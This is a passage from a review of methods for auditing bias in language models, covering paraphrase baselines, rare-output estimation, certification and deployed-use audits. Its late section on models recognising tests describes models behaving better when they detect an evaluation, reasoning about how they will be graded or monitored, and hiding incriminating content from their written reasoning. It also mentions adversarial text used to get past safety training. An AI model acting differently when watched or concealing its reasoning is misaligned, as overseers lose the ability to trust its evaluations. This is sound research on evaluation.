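Paraphrases can also shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. In the Q-Pain replication, matched paraphrases significantly changed GPT-2's average probability of denying treatment in all 28 comparisons, before correction for multiple testing. GPT-5.2's paraphrases may share a habitual style that shifts the other model's answers in one direction. A signed test of the attribute therefore needs a baseline that includes the sign of the paraphrases' effect, as the regression on Bias-in-Bios does.

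Studies of recent models have found small differences, mostly in one direction. In Young and Matthews's audit, patients explicitly labelled as Black received higher pain ratings than those labelled as White in 15 of 17 configurations, with a median difference of 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and a maximum of 0.15. Vohra and Ravikiran found that four of five models gave higher ratings to job applicants with Black names, by 0.05 points on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither pattern is conclusive. Young and Matthews's configurations all used the same cases, and some were the same model with different settings, so 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. Differences this small would matter only in decisions close to a threshold or across a very large number of decisions.

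Wording can itself disadvantage a group if its members write differently. A change in the answer affects the user whether it was caused by dialect or by a name. Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading level, calculated from word and sentence length, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. Subtracting the effect of wording isolates the effect of the attribute, but it can remove part of the disparity that users experience.

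### Problems with the baseline

Paraphrases may change the meaning, which makes the test too strict. The patient whose arms hurt when she sneezed asked, "Should I be worried?" In one long paraphrase, GPT-5.2 had her ask whether to "consider this urgent", although the model's task was to decide how urgently she needed care. If the answer changes because the paraphrase changed the meaning, the baseline rises, and a real effect of gender or style has to be larger to stand out. *Compared to What?* acknowledges that no rewording of a medical description is certain to preserve its meaning.

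Researchers can filter out the worst paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts and discarded 23 because at least one of two judges rejected the rewording or gave an invalid verdict. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) has a model check whether two questions make the same assumptions and could replace each other in the same context. Assumptions matter because a leading question can look like a simple rewording. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) studies this by pairing positive and negative framings of a patient's question with the same trial evidence. A model that checks paraphrases may still miss a change that a doctor would notice, so a medical audit should have clinicians read a sample.

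Other errors make the baseline too lenient. GPT-5.2 matched nearly all the gender edits in MedPerturb to within half a percentage point. But when a change of style affected more than 20% of the tokens, its rewordings usually fell short of the target, and those that did were 27 percentage points short on average. This may have slightly favoured the colourful edits on the smaller Llama model, which produced the only significant results. Two edits that change the same number of tokens may also disturb a model unequally, since an awkward or unusual word may affect it more than a common one.

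When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the gap between Black and White applicants seemed to reverse because the two groups' names were on different applications in that part of the test. When they compared names on the same applications, rewording had almost no effect on the gap.

*Compared to What?* also uses small samples, with 100 cases for MedPerturb and 70 for DiscrimEval. Failing to find an effect in so few cases does not show that the effect is negligible. To show that it is negligible, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable difference and run an *equivalence test*, which succeeds only if the confidence interval lies entirely within that margin.

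In Young and Matthews's results on the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. For decisions to offer an opioid, only 170 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points, and covering all of them took a margin of 16 points. The models passed the same significance test on both outcomes, but only the pain ratings support a claim that the groups received nearly equal treatment.

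### Applying the baseline to free text

The most sensitive measures in *Compared to What?* compare the probabilities of a few fixed options, such as "yes" and "no", at a single token. A page of medical advice has no such options, and many commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities. The paraphrase baseline does not require these probabilities, so an auditor can replace the JSD with a distance between two sets of sampled answers, such as the energy distance.

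For each patient description, the auditor could write one version with the gender swapped and five matched paraphrases, then draw ten answers to each of the seven prompts, including the original. The statistic would be the distance between the original answers and the swapped ones, minus the average distance between the original answers and the paraphrased ones, averaged over all patients. If the swap had no more effect than any other rewording, it would be interchangeable with the paraphrases. The auditor could therefore pick one of the six altered prompts at random for each patient, treat it as the swap, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times to get a p-value. With 100 patients, this takes 7,000 answers.

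A distance between two answers doesn't show which way they differ, so this design would miss the one-sided loss of referrals described above. To detect that loss, the auditor has to decide which content matters, such as advice to see a doctor today, and compare how often it appears in the answers to a male and a female version of each paraphrase.

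## Estimating how often rare outputs occur

Counting the answers that contain a piece of advice works well when the advice is common. A stereotype or dangerous error that appears once in 1,000 answers is much harder to count, although a model with millions of users could produce it every day. Contrastive input decoding can reveal some of these rare answers, but it does not show how often users would see them.

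### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor draws n answers to a prompt and finds none with the unwanted content. If the true probability of that content is p, a clean sample has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 clean answers, the rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean answers. The bound holds only if the auditor recognises the content every time. If a classifier catches only half of the biased answers, the rate could still be 6% after 100 answers without a flag.

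Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower rate over a higher one. A run of 520 clean results is 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence for one of those two rates over the other.

### Comparing two groups

Fairness audits have to tell two rates apart, which takes more answers than bounding one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about

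n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Kaur gives a sample size of 4,670 per group for detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%. If men receive a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and women once in 500, the same formula gives about 23,500 answers per group. The auditor would expect about 24 harmful answers for men and 47 for women. Detecting a doubling requires roughly the same number of harmful answers whenever the rates are low, so if both rates were 100 times lower, each group would need more than two million answers.

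Coupled sampling can reduce the sample size, but even if every run that gave men the harmful answer also gave it to women, the auditor would still need about 7,800 pairs.

Small counts are easy to overinterpret. With samples of equal size, five harmful answers for women and none for men would not be a significant difference at the 5% level, but six and none would be.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

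If 1% of answers are biased overall, every prompt might have a 1% chance of a biased answer, or one prompt in 100 might produce a biased answer every time. An auditor who draws one answer to each of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one biased answer in either case. With ten answers to each of ten prompts, the chance is still 63% if every prompt has the same 1% chance, but under 10% if one prompt in 100 produces all the biased answers.

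The standard correction, which Kaur recommends, is an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten answers to each of ten prompts, n_eff is 100 if ρ is 0, about 53 if ρ is 0.1, and 10 if ρ is 1. Adding new prompts therefore improves an estimate of the overall rate more than adding answers to the same prompts. Repeated answers help show whether an output is rare because few prompts produce it or because each prompt produces it only occasionally.

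Published figures do not always allow this distinction. Kaur discusses a report in which the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

Researchers also define rarity in different ways. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses greedy decoding and estimates the probability that a random prompt leads to a particular token, with target probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. By this definition, the 20% chance of "miscarriage" in the listeria example would count as zero. The alternative is to fix the prompt and estimate how often sampling produces a certain kind of answer.

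### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied fixed prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models into complying, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

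| Model | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This experiment shows how much we can miss by looking only at a single greedy answer. But it measured harmful answers, not demographic bias, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often models stereotype people.

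A request counts in the last column if even one answer in 10,000 is judged harmful, so the column does not show the chance that a user gets a harmful answer. This also makes the column sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would count even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge makes such mistakes less often, because a false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would probably have made the figure higher. The judge may still make more mistakes on other models' answers.

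### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing answers from a different model, the *proposal*, which is more prone to the behaviour. It then corrects for the difference between the models. With k answers y₁ to yₖ from the proposal, the estimate for prompt x is

Q̂(x) = (1/k) · Σ [ p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ] · h(yᵢ)

Here p is the probability of the answer under the model being audited, q is its probability under the proposal, and h is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

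If a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the proposal gives it once in five, about 10 of 50 answers from the proposal will be the harmful one. Each of those has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so the estimate is 10 × 0.005 / 50 = 0.001, which matches the model's true rate. The standard error is about 28% of the true rate. Sampling directly from the model would take about 12,500 answers to reach the same precision.

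The method works less well when the proposal favours the wrong harmful answers. In this example, the total probability is again 0.001, but two answers share it equally:

| Harmful answer | Audited model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0005 | 0.199 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

About 95% of samples of 50 contain no C, and the estimate is then around 0.0005, half the true value. When C appears, it adds 0.01 to the estimate, which makes it about ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but most are too low, and nothing in a typical sample reveals the problem. In a fairness audit, this could create a false gap. If the model insulted men and women equally often, but used mostly B for men and mostly C for women, most audits would find that it insulted men more.

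Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison tests the method only at probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000 and above. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of about 1 in 200 billion. Ordinary sampling could not check an estimate that small, and a proposal that missed the most likely harmful answers would produce one just as small.

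### Sampling only from the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the unwanted content. It then copies answers in groups that have few, which may be the groups most likely to produce that content, and drops some from crowded groups. The copies share the original answer's weight equally. If ten copies share a weight of 0.001 and three of them turn toxic, those three add 0.0003 to the estimate.

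The new method was tested on a small story-writing model. For one story opening, about a million ordinary samples contained 13 toxic stories, a rate of 12.4 per million. Each method was then used to make 40 estimates of this rate, with 14,336 samples per estimate. Estimates from one of the best versions of the new method averaged 12.9 per million with a standard deviation of 20, while those from Angell and colleagues' method averaged 16.7 with a standard deviation of 37.

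Liu and colleagues present the smaller error of the average as an advantage, but 13 stories are too few to support this, because the 95% interval for the reference rate runs from about 7 to 21 per million and includes both averages. The standard deviations are more informative. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 29, so the new method was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while importance sampling was less efficient than ordinary sampling. A single run of any of these methods could be far from the true rate.

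The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. For another opening, Liu and colleagues reused the same stories with a lower threshold for toxicity. The reference rate was 289 per million. Their method gave 285 to 330, depending on the version, but importance sampling gave only 121 because its proposal concentrated on the most toxic stories. An auditor using importance sampling would face the same problem if they read the answers and then decided to count milder stereotypes too.

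### A lower bound without sampling error

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid sampling error by searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities. If the search finds two different harmful answers, one with a probability of 3 in 10 million and the other 1 in 10 million, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 4 in 10 million. A poor search makes this lower bound too small to be useful, but the bound still holds as long as the answers counted are harmful.

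When an unfinished answer is already harmful, the method counts all its continuations as harmful at once. This assumes that nothing the model adds later can undo the harm, which is not true for every kind of bias. A model might mention a stereotype to reject it, and an auditor cannot tell that an answer omits antibiotics until the answer ends.

In one experiment, the researchers asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for dangerous information and used a list of forbidden terms to identify harmful answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, the lower bound on the frequency of harmful answers was about 1 in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%. The model can therefore give a harmful answer, but how often it does so remains very uncertain.

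To prove that an answer is more likely for women than for men, we would need a lower bound on its probability for women that exceeds the upper bound for men. The upper bound still comes from sampling and shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so this approach cannot establish a gap between two very small probabilities.

### What harmless rewording does to rare answers

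All these estimates apply to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without adversarial intent. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

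These are the most extreme of 25 rewordings, and the largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. But ordinary sampling shows that much of the effect is real. In a subset of 100 requests, 100 samples from Llama-3.1-8B included a harmful answer for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most harmful rewordings. Some rewordings also changed the request itself. One original request described a credit card dispute as a way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, but the rewording did not mention the trick.

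Comparing how often two names lead to a rare answer therefore requires a paraphrase baseline too, with a separate estimate for every paraphrase.

Angell and colleagues also use the variation between prompts to forecast risk. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a set of 2,000 new prompts has an 86% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts matched held-out data well. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. This makes the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

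### Certificates for counterfactual prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMCert-B, a framework for bounding the probability that a model gives unbiased answers to prompts differing only in a demographic group. It starts with a pair of prompts, such as one about a man and one about a woman in the same profession. It adds the same randomly generated text to the start of both, gets one answer to each, and passes the two answers to a bias detector. After 50 repetitions, it computes a 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* from the number of unbiased results.

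For k unbiased results, the lower end of this interval is the probability at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. With 40 unbiased results out of 50, the interval runs from 66% to 90%. With 50 out of 50, it runs from 93% to 100%, so even a perfect record leaves room for biased answers in 7% of cases. (The rule of three would give 6%, because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.)

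The researchers tested nine models on 250 pairs about gender and profession and 48 pairs about racial stereotypes. The added text was either a string of random tokens or a variation on texts that people had written to get around models' safety training. The table shows the gender results for six of the models, with bounds averaged over the 250 pairs.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Bounds, random tokens | Bounds, adversarial text |
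|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| Llama-2 13B | 99.7% or more | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

All six models look nearly unbiased without adversarial text. GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time even with the main adversarial text in its original form, so a test using that text alone would not have shown the effect of varying it. On racial stereotypes, GPT-4's bounds with adversarial text were 93–100%. Refusals counted as unbiased, which helped GPT-4, Claude and Llama in several tests. The bounds apply only to prompts with this kind of added text, which few ordinary users would write.

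The averaged bounds are as wide as those for a single pair, even though they draw on 12,500 repetitions. An auditor who wants the average rate could pool the results. If none of the 12,500 were biased, the upper bound on that rate would be about 0.03%. But pooling could hide one pair with a high rate, which separate certificates would be more likely to reveal.

The certificates depend on the detectors. For gender, the detector compares the regard scores of the two answers, but it also flags a pair if either answer scores badly enough on its own, so it can flag a model that insults men and women equally. On 490 pairs, the detector agreed with the majority of three annotators 76% of the time. It was right about 93% of the pairs it flagged but found only half of the pairs the annotators considered biased, so the true share of biased pairs in that sample was almost twice the flagged share. That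 ratio cannot hold for every model, because it would put Mistral's rate with adversarial text above 100%.

For race, the detector looks for phrases such as "I agree" and flags a pair if the model agrees with a stereotype about one group but not about the other. With only one random answer per prompt, it can flag a pair by chance. If a model agreed 30% of the time for both groups, the detector would flag 42% of pairs.

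### Reaching rare prompts in steps

Fifty repetitions are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure rare behaviour over a distribution of prompts by breaking a small probability into larger ones. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's answers and a score for how severe the behaviour is. If F₁ to Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

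P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

One experiment estimated how often a random prompt makes the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write at least 20,000 tokens. Among the first 1,000 prompts, the longest tenth of the answers had at least 479 tokens. The method then varied the prompts behind those answers and kept only the variations whose answers also had at least 479 tokens. A tenth of the answers in this new set had at least 992 tokens. After another round with 992 tokens as the minimum, 38.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 answers.

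The rarer the event, the more sampling the method avoids. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it estimated a rate of about 1 in 3,000 from 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling with the same number of answers would have produced only one or two such cases. The estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four set-ups the researchers checked, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

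The prompts are strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure selects from another model's vocabulary, so they look nothing like what users write. Replacing that model with a different one changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They used greedy decoding for the open models, so those figures measure only how rare the prompts are. They used the providers' default sampling for Claude and GPT-5.4, so those figures reflect both how rare the prompts are and how rare the answers are.

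RareTrap's tests covered very long and repetitive answers, not bias. To apply it to bias, an auditor would need a score that rises gradually, but a stereotype is often either present or absent. The distance between the answers to the male and female versions of a prompt could be that score. With random sampling, though, the search would also favour prompts whose answers vary a lot from run to run, even if gender had no effect on those answers.

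## Audits of realistic and deployed use

Researchers wrote most of the prompts described so far, and RareTrap's token strings are an extreme case. The differences they found may not appear in the tasks that people give to chatbots. The companies that run the chatbots can best check this, because they have the conversations.

### How ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name

ChatGPT can remember a user's name between conversations, and many users reveal theirs when they ask for help with an email. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, published in October 2024, examines how the name affects the answer when the request stays the same. OpenAI calls fairness towards the person using the chatbot *first-person fairness*. Most earlier audits concerned third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people whom institutions judge with the help of AI, such as job applicants.

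The researchers used real ChatGPT conversations and compared the answers for names associated with men and women and with four racial or ethnic groups. To keep the chats private, they used another model, GPT-4o, to identify the type of task, describe general patterns in how the answers differed, and judge whether a difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers checked that these descriptions were too general to identify anyone before publishing them. They also had people rate answers to publicly available chats. GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial ones.

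The quality of the answers did not depend on the user's name. But GPT-4o flagged a difference as reflecting a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases, and for older models the rate reached about 1% on some kinds of task. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, were the most likely to produce these differences. Users with female names also got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often.

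The 0.1% is an average over all requests, including those to debug code, where a stereotype is unlikely to appear. It also depends on judging one pair of answers at a time. Slightly simpler language may not look harmful in any single pair, but it could matter to someone who uses the chatbot every day. The study mainly covered English text and common US names.

### What OpenAI has published since

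The models in that study are now out of date, but OpenAI has turned the method into a fixed test and included it in the system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the answers for harmful differences between male and female names. The test has over 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the rate of harmful differences in normal use.

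That division is a weak point, because the ratio between difficult and ordinary requests may differ between models. The choice of requests also favours newer models. Some requests will have been chosen because GPT-4o mini happened to give a biased answer, and any other model would tend to do better on those. Requests that only a newer model handles badly are missing. The test can therefore show whether an old problem has shrunk, but it is poor at finding new ones.

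OpenAI already has a procedure that would avoid both problems. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. OpenAI could repeat the 2024 study for every new model by running this procedure twice on each conversation, once with a male name and once with a female name.

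According to The Decoder, OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show political bias. The company used its own definitions and a framework it developed mainly for English and the United States. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.1% for stereotypes, which counts differences between two answers rather than bias within a single answer.

### Dividing money among people in need

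Chatbot logs contain few decisions about who gets a job or a grant, so researchers have to construct those cases. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) has 600 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. To make them realistic, Lukk studied 1.3 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe before writing the templates by hand. Lukk used names to signal race and gender.

Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people. The table shows how each group fared on average across the models, relative to people with White names.

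| Task | Black names | Hispanic names | Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points gained) | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Ranking (places gained) | No clear effect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Lukk concludes that the format of an audit can reverse the direction of bias. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because only the Asian results are statistically significant in both directions, and the lower end of the interval for the Asian rating advantage is 0.005 points. The effects are also small, since a loss of 0.07 places amounts to dropping one place in about every 15 rankings.

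For the ranking and money tasks, Lukk wrote two versions of the test. In the open version, the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each person also had a different story, and Lukk matched names with stories in a balanced design to keep the effect of the names estimable.

In the open version, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the clearest exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the prompts that varied race. In the disguised version, the median model split the money equally in 2% of the prompts that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

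Part of that increase may be noise. Lukk averages the absolute size of each model's gap, which chance alone would make larger than zero. Suppose the amounts for two people in the same prompt typically differ by $1,000 because of their stories. Over 100 prompts, the average gap between two groups would then have a standard error of $100, and its expected absolute size would be about $80 even without bias. This noise disappears when a model splits the money equally. A permutation test on the names in the disguised appeals would show how much of the $121 is due to chance.

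The reason someone needed money had a much larger effect. People whose problems had an outside cause, such as being laid off, got $469 more than people who had made a poor choice, such as quitting a job. People who had made a poor choice got $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who said they had taken steps to change got $795 more. These effects were in the same direction across tasks and models. Whether these differences are a fault is a moral question, since many people make the same distinctions.

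### Names, prestige and framing

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) also compared the effect of names with other influences. It used 3,000 short cases written for the study in ten areas, such as hiring, lending and medicine, each in two versions. In one third of the cases, the two versions differed in a name or another demographic detail. In another third, they differed in the prestige of a source, for example a JP Morgan analyst or a retail investor's blog. In the rest, they differed in framing, for example saying that "95% of patients survived the procedure" or that 5% died.

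They tested 11 models, each on about 300 of the 3,000 cases. The table shows how often the decision changed. The third row is an average calculated from their results for the other eight areas.

| Area | Demographic details | Prestige | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Other eight areas | 1.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| All ten areas | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

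When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or replaced a single word with a synonym, about 5% of decisions changed. The overall averages for prestige and framing are not notably higher, which weakens their conclusion that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographics because prestige and framing matter more. Only three of the 30 combinations of area and change are clearly above 5%: prestige and framing in finance, and prestige in hiring. More than a third of all the changed decisions were in finance.

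The demographic rate of 2.2% is well below the baseline, which is puzzling because changing a name should affect a model's answers at least as much as changing a comma. Perhaps the baseline cases were less clear-cut, or perhaps models have learned to ignore names in particular. Either way, a baseline from different cases is less useful than a matched paraphrase of the same case, like those that changed the conclusions of several clinical audits.

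The prestige result is also harder to interpret, because a recommendation from a professional analyst may be better evidence than one from an anonymous blog. A model that responds to the difference is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. The two survival rates in the framing test, by contrast, express the same fact. An auditor should not class both prestige and framing as irrelevant influences without showing that the source provides no evidence.

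Basu and Chakraborty also built 300 cases from real criminal records in Florida's COMPAS data, which journalists had used to study a tool that predicts reoffending. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of these cases when the name or race changed, 14% when the source of a risk assessment changed, and 16% when the framing changed. For the invented criminal cases, the averages over all 11 models were 3.7%, 2.8% and 1.8%. This suggests that invented cases may understate how easily decisions change in real ones. But as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge, this compares one model with an average of 11, and the confidence interval for the 7.5% includes the 5% baseline.

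They also tried a remedy in which the model filled in a short form about each case, for example rating a borrower's credit as good, fair or poor, and a fixed rule made the decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of changed decisions fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the forms inconsistently. A form with a few broad categories can also hide small shifts in the model's judgement.

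### Why audits contradict one another

Lukk lists eight earlier audits of decisions about people. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found an advantage for these groups across 11 models, while Salinas and colleagues (2025) found a disadvantage on similar tasks with some of the same models.

One explanation is that the models were given different tasks. Lukk reports that Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but gave them lower salaries when considering one candidate at a time. That comparison changes both the task and the number of candidates in the prompt. *FairFund-Bench* has the same problem in its most important comparison, because its models rated appeals one at a time but ranked them in groups.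 It therefore can't show whether the task or the number of appeals caused the apparent reversal.

Format also does not explain most of the disagreement in Lukk's list. The four audits that found a disadvantage and the two that found an advantage all showed the model one person at a time. Lukk's own single ratings favoured minorities, as did those in the audits by Gaebler and colleagues and by Tamkin and colleagues (2023). Something else must explain why these results differ from those of the four audits that found a disadvantage, such as the names, the wording of the instructions or the model versions.

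Names are a plausible cause because they convey more than gender and race. Brian was most popular for American boys born in the early 1970s, and Ashley for girls born around 1990. If a model gives Brian and Ashley different career advice, it may be responding to an implied age difference of about 20 years. Names can also suggest social class. Using many names per group doesn't solve this if one group's names suggest older or more middle-class people on average.

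The evidence that class or age explains the conflicting audits is indirect. *FairFund-Bench* does not vary either one, so it cannot separate their effects from those of race. Tonneau and colleagues found that names, labels and dialect often lead to opposite conclusions, which shows that the choice of cue matters, but not that class or age is the reason. An auditor could test this by having people guess the age and class of each name's owner, then comparing groups of names that match on both.

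### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave better when they detect an audit. Lukk suggests this as a reason for the equal splits in the open version, where the purpose is obvious. When the appeals differed only in the stated cause of need instead of the name, the median model split the money equally just 3% of the time, so the tendency to split equally is specific to demographic differences.

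However, a model that didn't recognize the test could produce the same pattern. Nothing relevant justifies unequal amounts when two appeals differ only in the names, but many people would see a reason for them if one person was laid off and another was fired for drinking. The stories in the disguised version also differ, so the model again has grounds for an unequal split. The fall in equal splits is therefore not evidence of test recognition. Only the larger gap between groups could be evidence of it, and chance may account for some of that gap. Lukk accepts that equal treatment may be the correct response, and also suggests that models may have learned to respond this way from similar tests in their training data, without inferring anyone's purpose.

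The reasoning that models write before they answer provides more direct evidence. OpenAI had another model search GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for *metagaming*, its term for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer. Metagaming was very rare when the model continued real conversations, but much more common in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks. OpenAI likens a test where metagaming occurs to one whose questions the model saw in training.

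These results come from tests of aspects of alignment, such as honesty, and don't show how often models recognise a test of bias. Lukk cites a closer case, in which Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that prompts resembling an evaluation led to more desirable answers about gender.

Searching a model's written reasoning can also miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows and less likely to include incriminating information. The card also warns that a model that shows no failures in alignment tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. For fairness, it is safest to test on real conversations or on prompts that a model cannot easily tell from them.

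### Is unfairness an evaluation problem?

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that fairness failures in generative models persist mainly because researchers evaluate them badly. Two audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions, so it is unclear whether a remedy works or which model is better. In their Qwen audit, for example, a 5% limit on stereotype keywords would have flagged every group in the stories and none in the personnel memos.

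The proposed Fairness Card is a standard form on which auditors would record the prompts and how they chose them, the sampling settings, the number of answers per prompt, the scoring method, and how they treated refusals. Refusals matter because an audit that drops them will miss a model that helps one group but refuses another. The form would also record whether the auditor tested the model alone or the product that people use, with its filters and standing instructions.

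Vladimirova and colleagues name three findings that would weaken their case: conclusions stay the same across prompt types and sampling settings, refusals do not create unequal access, and different scoring methods rank models consistently. *FairFund-Bench* gives mixed evidence on the first. The effects of names changed with the format, as Vladimirova and colleagues predict, but the effects of the cause of need did not. Evaluations may therefore disagree most when the true effect is close to zero, because small choices in method can then easily reverse the sign of the measured effect.

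The audits contain little information about refusals. They also cannot settle the ranking question, because the differences between models are too small. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 appear in both new audits. They score 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 on *FairFund-Bench*'s scale of demographic bias, and they changed 0%, 2% and 2% of about 100 decisions each in Basu and Chakraborty's test.

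Better reporting would have helped in several of these cases. For example, the GPT-5.6 card's description of the name test omits how many answers OpenAI drew per request and how it counted refusals. A complete Fairness Card for every audit in Lukk's list would have helped readers look for the reason the results disagreed, but someone would still have had to test that reason by changing one design choice at a time.

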